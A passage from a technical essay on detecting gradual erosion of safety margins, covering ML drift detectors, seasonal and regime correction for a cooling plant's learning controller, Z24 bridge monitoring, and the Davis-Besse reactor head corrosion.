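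Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on three changes known to reduce accuracy. Heart Disease tests a model on patients from other hospitals, CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs collected to resemble an older one, and Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals. The table gives the share of changes detected from 50 inputs, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Test | Heart Disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
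|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test with learned features | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Two-sample test with a classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Group of separately trained networks | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On CIFAR-10.1, the two-sample tests raised an alarm no more often than expected by chance. The disagreement tests did far better there, but the classifier did best on the heart data. D3M's results on the heart data also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. With only ten inputs, it detected the three changes 38%, 40% and 89% of the time.

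Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records to test D3M on a harmless change. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then tested it on later half-years, where its accuracy hardly fell. D3M raised few false alarms and compared well with the other methods. When the researchers instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups, accuracy fell clearly and all the methods detected the change.

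The theory behind D3M assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, so it does not cover changes in that relation, which cannot be observed before outcomes are known. Under this assumption, if the deployed model loses accuracy on new inputs, there must be another model that fits the old data well but disagrees with the deployed model on the new inputs, because the true relation does both.

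The converse, that disagreement implies harm, is harder to prove. To show it, Nguyen and colleagues require the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ caps how much the probability of any event can differ between the old and new inputs, and ε allows for the models' errors. Disagreement between two models is one such event, so its rate can't rise by more than κ and the condition can never be met. The case for treating disagreement as a sign of harm therefore depends on the experiments.

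### Sequential tests for rising risk

An operator who repeats a batch test every day will eventually get a false alarm. In 2022, Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas published a test that an operator can check as often as desired. It calculates a lower bound on the model's average error since entering service and an upper bound on its average error before then. It raises an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The test assumes nothing about the kind of change, but it needs the outcome of each prediction immediately. It also averages over the whole time in service, so, as with DDM, a rise in error after a long healthy period changes the average only slowly.

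*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing outcomes with a second model's predictions of the first model's errors, based on the inputs. These predictions are usually poor, so the test uses them only to separate high errors from low ones. The engineer uses labelled data to choose one threshold for the true error and another for the predicted error. Inputs above the second threshold are flagged, and the thresholds are chosen so that at most a fifth of flagged inputs have low true errors. In service, the test tracks the share of inputs that are flagged, subtracts an allowance for wrong flags and compares the result with the share before deployment.

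Amoukou and colleagues tested this on thousands of artificial changes to four datasets, then on census data, where they applied income-prediction models to data from other US states and later years. They also tested a simpler version that tracks the average predicted error.

| Changes | Quantity tracked | Harmful changes detected | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Average predicted error | 67% | 41% |
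| Artificial | Share of high predicted errors | 83% | 11% |
| Census | Average predicted error | 1% | 19% |
| Census | Share of high predicted errors | 48% | 1.9% |

The artificial changes counted as harmful only if the same test raised an alarm when given the true outcomes, so the 83% measures agreement with that labelled version of the test. In the census data, any rise in error counted as harmful, which probably explains part of the drop to 48%. Detection there came on average 427 predictions after the change, which would be over a year at one prediction a day.

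The false-alarm guarantee assumes that wrongly flagged cases do not become more common in service. No guarantee covers missed changes. If the relation changes for inputs that the second model classifies as easy, the test will not detect the change.

### Conformal martingales

A conformal martingale is a running score that works like a gambler's capital, much like the score with which Cao and colleagues test barrier certificates. The monitor first measures how strange each new observation is, for example by the size of the forecast error. It then calculates p, the share of the reference observations and the new one that are at least as strange as the new one. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A simple bet on small values multiplies the capital by

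1 − (p − 0.5)

so p = 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and p = 0.9 by 0.6. As with the barrier-certificate score, an alarm at 100 times the starting capital has a false-alarm probability of at most 1%. Fourteen observations in a row with p = 0.1 would take the capital there.

An ordinary martingale of this kind responds to any change that affects the strangeness scores, harmful or not. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds a second martingale that uses only the inputs. When this input martingale grows large enough, WATCH starts reweighting the reference data to resemble the current inputs, which lets it adapt to mild changes. If the main martingale still raises an alarm after reweighting starts, the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to work. If the main martingale raises an alarm while the input martingale stays low, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

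In a harmless change to medical-spending data, the ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms, while WATCH adapted and raised none on average. For harmful changes in the relation, Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, allowing each a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm:

| Dataset | WATCH, mean delay | Podkopaev and Ramdas, mean delay |
|---|---|---|
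| Medical spending | 116 observations | 537 observations |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 observations | 603 observations |
| Superconductors | 173 observations | 803 observations |

The impossibility argument does not apply to WATCH because its main martingale uses true outcomes. Its false-alarm guarantee requires that a new observation not depend on the order of earlier values, though it may depend on the values themselves. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a correction. Raw readings from a control loop, such as temperatures, break the condition because each depends mostly on the one before it. The errors of a good forecast may come close to meeting it.

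A larger problem for control is that all these tests define harm as worse prediction. They can therefore miss the cooling plant's ramp, as can the drift detectors that monitor forecast errors. WATCH's reweighting could even adjust for the ramp as if it were a mild change in the inputs. The engineer has to choose an outcome that reflects safety, such as whether the day's lowest margin fell below 1.5 °C, and apply the test to that.

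### Buying a few outcomes

Drift tests that use outcomes work less well when those outcomes arrive late. Alencar and colleagues ran the drift detector ADWIN on an artificial data stream with four sudden changes and found that delayed labels substantially impaired detection, lowered the model's accuracy and prolonged its recovery after each change.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, present Drift2Act, which pays for a small number of labels when it needs them. It monitors unlabelled signals, such as changes in the internal representation and in the model's confidence. When these look suspicious, it requests more labels, chosen at random from the latest 1,024 decisions. From n labels it calculates an upper bound on the current error rate:

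U = (error rate in the sample) + √(ln(π²n²/(6δ)) / (2n))

where δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. If U exceeds a limit, the system hands decisions to a fallback, such as human review, and schedules a return to an earlier version or retraining. The random choice is essential, because a sample of only the suspicious cases would not represent the window. Given a random sample, the bound holds whatever kind of drift has occurred.

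On the tissue images, the system broke its risk limit at no step with the bound in place, at 7 steps without it, and at 46 when it raised alarms but took no action. Lamaakal and colleagues also compared gradual and sudden drift on altered photographs:

| Drift | Steps to detect | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 15 | 58 |
| Fast ramp | 16 | 63 |
| Slow ramp | 19 | 72 |

They conclude that gradual drift is mainly a problem of "verification pacing", meaning that the system checks too late because risk approaches its limit slowly. Their results fit this explanation, but they measure the delay for a ramp from its midpoint, when half the change has already happened. For the cooling plant, the delay would be counted from day 300. The experiments used image classifiers, apart from one stream of product reviews, and none involved a physical controller.

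The alarms seem to have come from the unlabelled signals, since lengthening the label delay from 0 to 100 steps on the tissue images only increased the detection time from 20 to 21 steps. Recovery slowed more, from 54 to 78 steps, so labels evidently helped to confirm that the system was safe again. An unobservable change would have given no early warning, and Drift2Act would have had to detect it from the few labels it requests in quiet periods.

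The published bound is also too loose for the reported results. With 64 labels, the most that Drift2Act requests at one step, and δ = 0.05, the bound's square-root term is about 0.30. The limit was 0.20, so even 64 correct answers could not have certified normal operation, which would take about 173. Yet Lamaakal and colleagues report unnecessary interventions in only about a tenth of the steps that were already safe, so the experiments must have used a tighter bound or more labels than the stated settings allow. A tighter bound is possible in principle, since the 3/n rule gives a bound of about 0.047 from 64 labels for a single check with no errors.

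### What can stand in for an incident

Drift2Act can obtain labels because a person can look at a picture and name what it shows, but no one can look up whether yesterday's setpoint would have caused an incident if a pump had tripped. A plant operator therefore needs substitutes for such labels, and the impossibility argument applies to each substitute to a different extent.

| Change in the cooling plant | Near misses | Physical tests | Simulation from logged states | Expert review |
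|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller learns warmer settings | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible if compared with the first version |
| Exchanger fouls | Visible in valve events | Visible | Hidden until engineers refit the simulator | Visible in effort trends |
| Thermometer reads low | Hidden | Visible with a second thermometer | Hidden | Visible in calibration records |
| Standby pump starts more slowly | Hidden until a real trip | Visible | Hidden | Visible in maintenance records |
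| Servers tolerate less heat | Hidden | Visible only if the test includes servers | Hidden | Visible if the manufacturer reports it |

Near misses, such as crossings of 25.0 °C, are real outcomes that occur earlier and more often than incidents. They are direct evidence of how the plant is behaving, but using them to judge incident risk assumes that the relation between near misses and incidents is stable. If the servers' tolerance falls by 1 °C, the same number of near misses means a higher risk of an incident.

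Simulation from logged states is most useful for changes in the controller. It is less useful for an ageing plant, because a simulator fitted when the exchanger was clean still uses the old relation between commands and temperatures. Its output is calculated from the inputs and adds no information about how the plant has changed.

Expert review is the closest equivalent to the labels that Drift2Act obtains. If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen decisions and object to none, the share they would reject is below 1% with 95% confidence. That measures agreement with the reviewers, who may miss the same problems as the controller. Each step of the ramp is only 0.005 °C, so a reviewer who sees one decision at a time would probably approve them all. The impossibility argument also applies to reviewers unless they have information that the monitor lacks, such as an inspection of the exchanger.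 Their time is also expensive. When Lamaakal and colleagues made labels ten times as costly, their system used fewer of them and took 70 steps to recover instead of 58.

The argument applies least to physical tests, because the operator creates the rare condition and observes what follows. The operator should measure the result instead of recording only a pass or fail. Twelve successful pump-trip tests in a year rule out only failure rates above 22%, at 95% confidence. But if recovery lengthens from five minutes to six, the peak temperature rises from 26.0 to 26.4 °C, and the operator can see that the plant has lost 0.4 °C of margin even though it passed the test.

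When erosion is slow, the operator can schedule these tests according to the remaining margin. Suppose a simulated trip leaves the plant with 1.0 °C of margin, the operator wants to keep at least 0.5 °C, and learning and fouling together can remove at most 0.01 °C a day. The next test is due within 50 days. If it shows 0.7 °C, the one after that is due within 20 days. The schedule covers only gradual losses, not sudden ones such as a standby pump seizing the day after it passes a test.

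## Can erosion be told from season, load and operating regime?

A simulated pump trip usually leaves less margin in August than in February, even if nothing in the plant has changed. Most other signals an operator might follow also vary with weather and load, often by more than they change because of erosion. *Unsupervised and explainable authorization of change point in multivariate industrial data* (2026) cites an industry review of more than 60 patents and papers on rotating machinery. The review traced most false alarms to fixed thresholds that could not separate faults from normal operating variation.

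### The Z24 bridge

The best evidence comes from Z24, a Swiss motorway overpass. Engineers monitored it for almost a year, then damaged it in stages before its demolition in 1998. They tracked its natural frequencies, the rates at which a structure vibrates when disturbed. These fall when the structure loses stiffness, but they also change with temperature.

On the Z24 bridge, temperature had roughly four times the effect of damage. *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022) puts the effect of temperature at about 30% and that of damage at about 7%. The first natural frequency alone gives a similar ratio. It ranged from about 3.8 to 4.6 Hz over the year (Soo Lon Wah, Chen and colleagues, *Damage detection under temperature conditions using PCA*). In the damage tests, it fell from 3.88 to 3.69 Hz after engineers lowered a pier by 95 mm (Brincker, Andersen and Zhang, *Modal Identification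 and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge*, 2002). Z24 is not unusual in its sensitivity to temperature, which changed the frequencies of the Westend bridge in Berlin by up to 10%, according to *Structural Health Monitoring of a Prestressed Concrete Bridge*.

How much damage changes the frequency also depends on the kind of damage. Late in the tests, the engineers cut six of the bridge's 16 tendons, the steel cables that keep the concrete in compression. The first natural frequency was then 3.83 Hz, less than 1% below the 3.86 Hz measured as a reference after the pier tests. Brincker and colleagues point out that natural frequencies depend on stiffness, not strength. Even with a perfect correction for temperature, this frequency would therefore not measure the safety margin.

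### A season that hides a ramp

Suppose that the cooling plant's inlet temperature also follows the seasons, averaging 25.0 °C in midsummer and 23.0 °C in midwinter, and that the usual ramp of 0.005 °C a day starts at the summer peak.

| Days since the ramp began | Normal for the season | With the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 °C | 25.0 °C |
| 91 | 24.0 °C | 24.5 °C |
| 182 | 23.0 °C | 23.9 °C |
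| 274 | 24.0 °C | 25.4 °C |
| 365 | 25.0 °C | 26.8 °C |

In autumn, the season lowers the temperature up to three times as fast as the ramp raises it. The average temperature stays within its normal yearly range until about day 257. A year after the ramp began, the temperature is 1.8 °C higher than in the same week of the previous year, a difference of nearly seven standard errors, but by then only 0.2 °C of the average margin is left.

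An operator who already has a healthy year on record can detect the erosion sooner by comparing each week, as it ends, with the same week of that year. The difference passes three standard errors after about 160 days. The average temperature is then only 23.9 °C, so the alarm comes while the plant still looks cool. The healthy year has to stay the reference, because the difference from the previous year would level off at 1.8 °C.

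Without a healthy year on record, the operator might try to estimate the season and the ramp together, but cannot separate them with less than a full cycle of data. A seasonal curve fitted to the first half-year in the table, with the date of the peak known, absorbs more than 98% of the ramp's variance. The operator would see almost no trend and a mild season, with a swing of about 0.6 °C either way instead of 1 °C. If the date of the peak must also be estimated, the curve still absorbs about 61% of the ramp's variance over one year and 15% over two.

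### Regression and regime models

Regression corrects for the actual weather instead of the calendar. Peeters and De Roeck (2001) used data from the undamaged Z24 bridge to model each frequency as a function of temperature, then compared new measurements with the model's predictions. A measurement outside the model's confidence interval probably had a cause other than temperature.

For the cooling plant, an engineer would first fit an equation to healthy data, such as

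expected inlet temperature = 24.0 + 0.1 × (outdoor temperature − 15) + 0.2 × (load − 8)

with temperatures in °C and load in hundreds of kilowatts. On a day with 25 °C outdoors and a load of 900 kW, the equation gives 25.2 °C. If the reading is 25.6 °C, the unexplained part is 0.4 °C, and the engineer puts that number on the control chart. This also improves on the same-week comparison. If one July is 3 °C warmer outdoors than the last, the inlet will be 0.3 °C warmer, which an uncorrected comparison would mistake for 60 days of the ramp.

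Subtracting the expected value corrects only the average. In *Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring*, Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss (2026) point out that weather can also change how much measurements scatter and how strongly they are correlated. If the cooling plant's readings scatter by 0.3 °C in winter and 0.7 °C in summer, an alarm set 1.5 °C above the expected value is five standard deviations out in winter but about two in summer. For each pair of signals, Neumann and colleagues multiply the deviations from their expected values, then fit a second model that predicts these products from the weather. The second model gives the normal scatter and correlation for the day's weather. Some versions of the method become unreliable with many weather variables, because few past days resemble the present one in all of them.

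A single equation can also fail when the plant or structure behaves differently in different conditions. Below freezing, the asphalt on Z24 stiffened the bridge, so frequency changed with temperature much more steeply than in warm weather. Soo Lon Wah and colleagues therefore sorted 2,000 healthy measurements into a cold group and a warm group and fitted a line to each. They calculated each new measurement's distance from the appropriate line and raised an alarm if that distance was more than three standard deviations above its healthy average. They correctly classified 99% of the healthy measurements and 97.2% of the damaged ones.

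With roughly hourly measurements, a 1% error rate means a false alarm about every four days, so an operator would still need to average the results or wait for several alarms in a row. All the measurements taken with damage present also fell in the warm group, so the test does not show whether the cold model can detect damage.

Detection can also depend on where the boundary between regimes lies. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *An Improved Kernel Entropy Component Analysis for Damage Detection*, describe a two-regime method that missed the damage to Z24 when it switched models at −0.77 °C but detected it when it switched at 0.615 °C. Without records of real damage, an operator could not have tested in this way which temperature was right.

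### Principal components and cointegration

Some methods need no weather data because they estimate the weather's effect from several signals that respond to it together. Principal component analysis finds the combination of signals that varies most. The engineer assumes this combination represents the environment, removes it and monitors the remainder. In the cooling plant, hot weather raises both the inlet temperature and the valve opening, while a controller that learns warmer settings raises the temperature and lowers the valve opening. The ramp would therefore stand out in the remainder. However, removing the combination would also remove most of the effect of a fault that moved both signals in the same direction as hot weather.

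Standard principal component analysis also assumes that the signals are linearly related. On Z24, where the second frequency has a nonlinear relation to the others, it did worst of the methods that Hu and colleagues compared. Their own method, which removes the periodic part of each signal and allows for nonlinear relations, did best. However, they trained on all the healthy measurements, so they measured false alarms on data the model had already seen. When they trained on only 40% of the healthy data, false alarms appeared because that portion included too little cold weather, but there were none when they trained on 80%.

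Cointegration looks for a weighted combination of changing signals that stays steady while the system is healthy. *A topological analysis of cointegrated data* (Gowdridge, Cross and colleagues, 2022) applies it to the first four natural frequencies of the Z24 bridge to remove the effect of temperature. Suppose the cooling plant serves two halls, and the season moves the first hall's temperature by 1 °C either way and the second's by 0.5 °C. The first temperature minus twice the second then has no seasonal swing. If erosion warms only the first hall, this combination rises by 0.005 °C a day from the start, but it stays flat if erosion warms both halls in the same two-to-one proportion as the season.

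### Sister units and standard tests

Another way to remove the effect of weather is to compare a plant with a similar one nearby. This works only if the second plant's safety margin is not eroding in the same way. Two plants that run the same learned controller may warm together, and the difference between them would then not reveal the erosion. A better comparison is a hall that stays under the old controller or conventional rules.

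An operator can also repeat a standard test, such as the monthly hour at full chiller output described earlier, but weather still affects the result. If the chillers lose half a percentage point of capacity for each extra degree outdoors, a test at 30 °C will show ten points less than one at 10 °C, the same drop as ten months of fouling would cause. The operator therefore has to test at similar outdoor temperatures or correct the result. In *Data Set of Load Tests and Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), engineers placed known masses on a concrete bridge and tracked its vibrations. The added mass did not obviously change the vibrations, so the data are useful for testing how small a change a method can detect despite temperature effects.

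| Method | Data needed | Erosion it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same week in different years | One healthy year, and similar weather in both years | Erosion before the reference year |
| Regression | Weather and load, measured over a full healthy cycle | Erosion during the training period |
| Regime models | Enough healthy data in every regime | A slow move into a new regime |
| Principal components | Several related signals in all seasons | Erosion that resembles the weather |
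| Cointegration | Several signals with a shared trend | Erosion in the same proportions as that trend |
| Sister unit | A second plant with similar weather and load | Erosion in both plants |
| Standard test | A fixed procedure and a record of conditions | Losses that the test does not exercise |

### When the controller chooses the regime

A learning controller sets part of its own operating regime, such as how many pumps run, how far the valve opens and which setpoint applies. If an engineer corrects the data for these settings, the correction can also remove the signs of erosion.

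Suppose the cooling plant's inlet air averages 23.9 °C on days with four pumps running and 24.5 °C on days with three, in the same weather and at the same load. At first, the controller uses three pumps on one day in six, and the overall average is 24.0 °C. It then learns to save electricity by using three pumps on five days in six, and the average rises to 24.4 °C. An engineer who compares only days with the same number of pumps running finds no change, even though the plant has lost 0.4 °C of margin.

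A causal diagram shows which corrections are safe. Each arrow below points from a cause to its effect:

- weather and server load → inlet temperature
- weather and server load → number of pumps → inlet temperature
- controller version → number of pumps → inlet temperature

To find the full effect of a new controller version on temperature, the engineer should adjust for weather and server load, which affect the temperature but do not depend on the controller. The controller changes the temperature through the number of pumps, the valve opening and the setpoint, so adjusting for these blocks the effect the engineer wants to measure.

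Adjusting for the number of pumps running is right when the engineer wants to know whether the plant itself has aged. Suppose fouling also warms the air by 0.2 °C, however many pumps are running. With weather and load held constant, the overall average then rises by 0.6 °C, from 24.0 to 24.6 °C. With the number of pumps held constant as well, the rise is only 0.2 °C. The plant therefore accounts for 0.2 °C and the controller's choices for the other 0.4 °C. An operator who calculates only the rise with pumps held constant will schedule a cleaning but miss the controller's contribution.

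Whether the engineer should adjust for a variable sometimes depends on how the site works. If a pump is out for repair, the controller did not choose to run fewer pumps, so the engineer should adjust for the outage. Server load normally doesn't depend on the controller, but if a scheduler moves jobs to another site whenever the air gets warm, load becomes partly a consequence of the controller's settings. The log therefore has to record why each variable changed as well as its value.

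Software that identifies operating regimes automatically can make the same mistake without anyone choosing the variable. If it groups days by all the recorded signals, it may put three-pump days in their own group and compare them only with each other.

### Change records and new regimes

Software companies face this problem on a much larger scale. In 2018, *Robust and Rapid Adaption for Concept Drift in Software System Anomaly Detection*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, reported more than 3,000 lasting shifts a day in the performance measures of the Chinese search company Sogou. Operators expected more than 80% of them. Software changes caused 95% of the shifts, mostly when operators moved traffic between servers, and holidays caused the rest.

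StepWise, the system developed by Ma and colleagues, detects a shift, checks it against records of software and traffic changes, and asks an operator whether it was expected. If it was, StepWise rescales the anomaly detectors to the new level. This roughly tripled the detectors' average score for detection and precision combined. The method works because most changes at Sogou are dated and recorded. If a controller updates itself every day, however, every rise in temperature will coincide with a recorded change, so a record alone doesn't explain the rise. Each record would have to state the change's expected effect, such as a 0.3 °C rise in inlet temperature from hotter servers. Ma and colleagues also left out measures of resources such as processor use, because operators usually care only whether those reach their limits, but such measures are among the most important to follow for margin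 erosion.

*Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to tell failures from changes of product, using simulated data from a steel-rolling mill. When a detector finds a change, the model that looks for defects is updated, and the software shows the operator how the updated model uses each sensor. When a bearing began to fail, the typical contribution of one motor-current signal fell below zero, which could prompt an operator to investigate. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues warn that without such a check, a model may adapt to a failure as if it were a new product. Their change detector is similarly weak at detecting slow change, because it adds each new reading to its reference until it raises an alarm.

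Other recent methods resolve the ambiguity in ways that would make erosion easier to miss. *MORA* (2026) uses a longer stretch of data to recognise when an apparently abnormal change is part of a coherent move to a new regime. A learning controller's ramp is also a coherent move, so the method could accept it as normal, and the paper already counts sensor ageing among normal changes. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) advises operators to suspend anomaly decisions after a regime change and retrain on the new normal data. Like any automatic reset, this can cause the detector to treat a reduced margin as normal.

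Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, keep a library of normal patterns and switch each one on or off based on how often it has occurred recently. A summer pattern can then be normal in summer without being normal all year. On six real datasets, the method matched or beat eight others. But it subtracts the average from each pattern before comparing them. If the cooling plant warmed from 24.0 to 26.5 °C but kept the same daily temperature curve, the patterns before and after the warming would look identical.

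Sorting data into regimes also leaves fewer readings in each, which can cause false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring periods with five drift detectors. One was the population stability index, which compares the share of readings in each of several ranges with the share in a reference sample. It often gave false alarms with fewer than about 200 readings. With ten equally likely ranges and a large reference sample, chance alone gives an average index of about 9/n for n readings. For 30 daily readings, that is 0.3, three times a common alarm level of 0.1. The cooling plant would need 200 days in a single regime to bring the average down to 0.045.

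## Does a visible trend get acted on? The Davis-Besse reactor head

If a chart still shows erosion after an operator has corrected it for season, load and operating regime, someone has to believe it and act on it. Sidney Dekker doubts that people inside a drifting system will. In his view, their reference for what is normal moves with the system, so today looks much like last month, and the drift is obvious only to investigators who know how it ended.

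The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is a good test of whether people act on a visible trend, because its staff recorded the signs of a slow leak for years. In March 2002, they found that boric acid had dissolved a hole through the carbon steel of the reactor vessel's lid. The *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), concludes that the event was preventable and that the NRC itself had known of the symptoms for years.

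### From a cracked nozzle to missing steel

The reactor's cooling water is at about 150 times atmospheric pressure and contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The lid, called the head, is carbon steel 168 mm thick with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine metal tubes called nozzles pass through it, most of them for the control rods.

The plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), reconstructed the damage in its root-cause report, *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002). A crack probably started in nozzle 3 around 1990 and had gone through the nozzle wall by 1994 to 1996. At first, the escaping water boiled away at once and left dry boric acid, which does little harm to hot steel. As the crack lengthened, more water came through and cooled the surrounding steel enough for the acid to stay liquid. Concentrated liquid acid can remove up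 to about 100 mm of steel a year. FENOC estimates that corrosion sped up around 1998 and dissolved about 16 kg of the head over four years.

The plant shut down in February 2002 to refuel and inspect the nozzles. After workers machined nozzle 3 for repair, it tipped sideways, which solid steel around it would have prevented. They then found the cavity, where only the lining remained over an area of 130 to 190 cm². The lining averaged about 7.6 mm thick and had been holding back the reactor's full pressure, which it was not designed to do. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit for the US Congress, adds that the lining bulged slightly and showed evidence of cracking. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

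### Four records of one leak

The leak affected four things that the plant recorded. Two radiation monitors drew air from the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, through filters that chemistry staff replaced. Boric acid collected on the fins of air coolers in the same building. A system engineer tracked the air pressure in the coolers, which falls as the fins clog, and arranged for crews to clean the coolers.

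During refuelling shutdowns, engineers filmed the head through small drainage openings, and decontamination crews cleaned it. Staff also calculated how much cooling water was leaking from unknown places about once a day. The plant's licence allowed up to 1 gallon (3.8 litres) a minute of this unidentified leakage.

| Period | Monitor filters changed | Air coolers cleaned | Deposits on the head | Unidentified leakage (gallons a minute) |
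|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to mid-1998 | Monthly | Not needed | 1996: mostly white powder; 1998: red and white, with fist-sized clumps | About 0.05 |
| Late 1998 to April 1999 | Weekly | 17 times | No inspection | Up to 0.8 |
| May 1999 to March 2000 | Every two days in summer 1999 | Twice | No inspection | 0.15–0.25 |
| April 2000 to May 2001 | Every three days by April 2001 | Nine times | April 2000: hard and red-brown, blocking some openings | 0.1–0.3 |
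| June 2001 to February 2002 | Every two days by November | Never | February 2002: about 410 kg | 0.1–0.3, higher from October |

The staff had a good explanation for the first jump. In October 1998, engineers changed the discharge piping of some leaking safety valves, so steam that had gone to a tank escaped into the containment instead. Leakage rose and the coolers clogged. The plant shut down in April 1999 to fix the valves, and leakage fell sharply but remained three to five times its average for 1995 to 1998. The filters also kept clogging, and in May they began to turn brown.

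From then on, staff mostly blamed the flanges, the bolted joints above the head that had leaked for years, and also used them to explain the deposits. In April 2000, workers tried to remove the rock-hard boric acid with crowbars and then with hot water. The work on the head took 282 hours instead of the planned 30, and they still left deposits near the centre, which they could hardly see or reach.

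### What the regulator's indicator showed

In April 2000, the NRC began to grade plants with colour-coded indicators. The leakage indicator was green up to half the permitted limit, or 0.5 gallons a minute at Davis-Besse. The plant never exceeded that after grading began, so the indicator stayed green while the last of the steel dissolved. The earlier peak of 0.8 in April 1999 would have led to a white grade and an extra inspection, but the grade would have reflected mainly leakage from the safety valves.

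The leakage reading of 0.2 gallons a minute was well below the limit of 1, but the margin that mattered was the thickness of the steel, which nobody was measuring. FENOC calculates that a leak of 0.00001 gallons a minute would leave easily visible deposits on a clean head, while a plant with no known problems can show unidentified leakage of up to 0.03 gallons a minute. FENOC therefore calls leakage "at best a late-term indicator" of a cracked nozzle.

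Comparing leakage with the plant's own past would have worked better than comparing it with the limit. Single readings varied by 0.05 to 0.1 gallons a minute. If the standard deviation was 0.1 and the readings were independent, a 30-day average would have a standard error of about 0.018. A rise from 0.05 to 0.15 gallons a minute would then be more than five standard errors, or more than three if successive days were correlated with φ = 0.5. Comparison with a fixed reference from before the valve problem would have revealed the remaining leak within about a month of the repair.

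### A trend test on the filters

The filter changes allow a similar test. Let x be the number of days between changes. A CUSUM for a fall in the average interval from 30 days to 10 is

S = max(0, S + ln 3 − x/15), with an alarm when S exceeds 4.6

A normal month between filter changes lowers S by 0.9, and an interval of two days raises it by almost 1. If the intervals vary at random around 30 days, false alarms are on average at least 100 filter changes apart, or about eight years. The plant normally changed its filters on a schedule, so the intervals would have varied much less and false alarms would have been even rarer.

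FENOC's log for one of the two monitors gives this result:

| Log entry, May 1999 | Days since the previous entry | S |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | – | 0 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 17 | 2 | 1.93 |
| 20 | 3 | 2.83 |
| 22 | 2 | 3.79 |
| 23 | 1 | 4.83 |

The alarm comes on 23 May 1999. The first three entries record only low air flow, which could have come from water in the sampling pipes, a familiar problem after a restart. If we start instead from the first brown filter, on 20 May, the alarm comes on 27 May.

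The alarm might have come even earlier, because the two investigations give different dates for when the filters began to clog. NRC dates the weekly filter changes from late 1998. If that is right, the CUSUM would have raised an alarm after eight changes, by the end of February 1999. FENOC dates the clogging from March. It also states that filters lasted one to three weeks from May 1999, but its log has entries for this monitor on 38 of the 74 days from 20 May to 1 August.

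An alarm in February would have pointed to a real leak in the safety valves that everyone knew about. The May alarm is more informative because it came after the valve repair. But plant staff filed a report on 23 May that the filters needed changing more often, so the CUSUM would have added no new information.

Another 1,017 days passed before workers found the cavity. In the cooling plant, Gan's EWMA chart detects the ramp an average of 43 days sooner than a Shewhart chart. If the plant's operator took 1,017 days to respond to either chart's alarm, the average temperature would pass the limit more than a year before anyone acted.

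### An explanation for every sign

The staff could attribute each sign to a minor leak they already knew about, and they seldom checked whether that explanation held. The valve repair gave them a way to check, because the filters should have returned to monthly changes if the valves had been the only source. When that did not happen, some staff supposed that dust from the shutdown was still in the air. In August 1999, the plant put four large air filters in the containment to remove the dust. These ran until October with no notable effect, which should have counted against the dust theory.

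Flange leaks were not a much better explanation for the clogged coolers. Staff inspected the flanges during the 1999 shutdown and found no leaks. In April 2000, they found and repaired leaking flanges, but the coolers were clogging again by June. Earlier flange leaks had not clogged the coolers, as FENOC later pointed out, and no one had explained the rust.

Laboratory work did not settle the matter. In July 1999, a laboratory found that the brown material was mainly iron oxide and that its granular appearance pointed to corrosion. A memorandum that November concluded that the material probably came from a very small steam leak high up in the containment. The memorandum added that the rust did not seem to come from general corrosion of bare metal, which could have reassured a reader.

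Meanwhile, the plant kept adjusting the monitors. In 1999 it asked the NRC to relax the rule that could force a shutdown when both monitors were out of service, and the NRC agreed. In April 2001, staff moved one monitor's sampling point, which made the filters last longer but may have made the monitor worse at detecting leaks. That November, they removed the iodine cartridges, which had been setting off frequent alarms.

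No department had reason to see all four records together. FENOC concludes that people at every level failed to connect them, and that the plant's status report for late 2001 contained inconsistent conclusions about the signs. The coolers even stopped needing cleaning after May 2001, although the leak was probably growing. FENOC suggests that the growing cavity may have released coarser particles, which settled before they reached the coolers. An operator who judged the leak by the coolers alone would have thought it had stopped.

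The NRC's resident inspectors at the plant knew most of the same facts. The senior inspector learned of the boric acid on the head in April 2000 but did not follow up or tell a supervisor. According to GAO, the NRC considered the operator a good performer, so it inspected it less and asked fewer questions.

### Postponed inspections

A direct look at the centre of the head could have settled the question. In 1990, engineers proposed cutting larger access openings in the structure around the head. The plant cancelled the project, revived it in 1994 and then deferred it at least 11 times. In 1995, a manager wanted more evidence that the extra assurance was worth $250,000. Cost and schedule pressures delayed the work, much as Rasmussen's model would predict.

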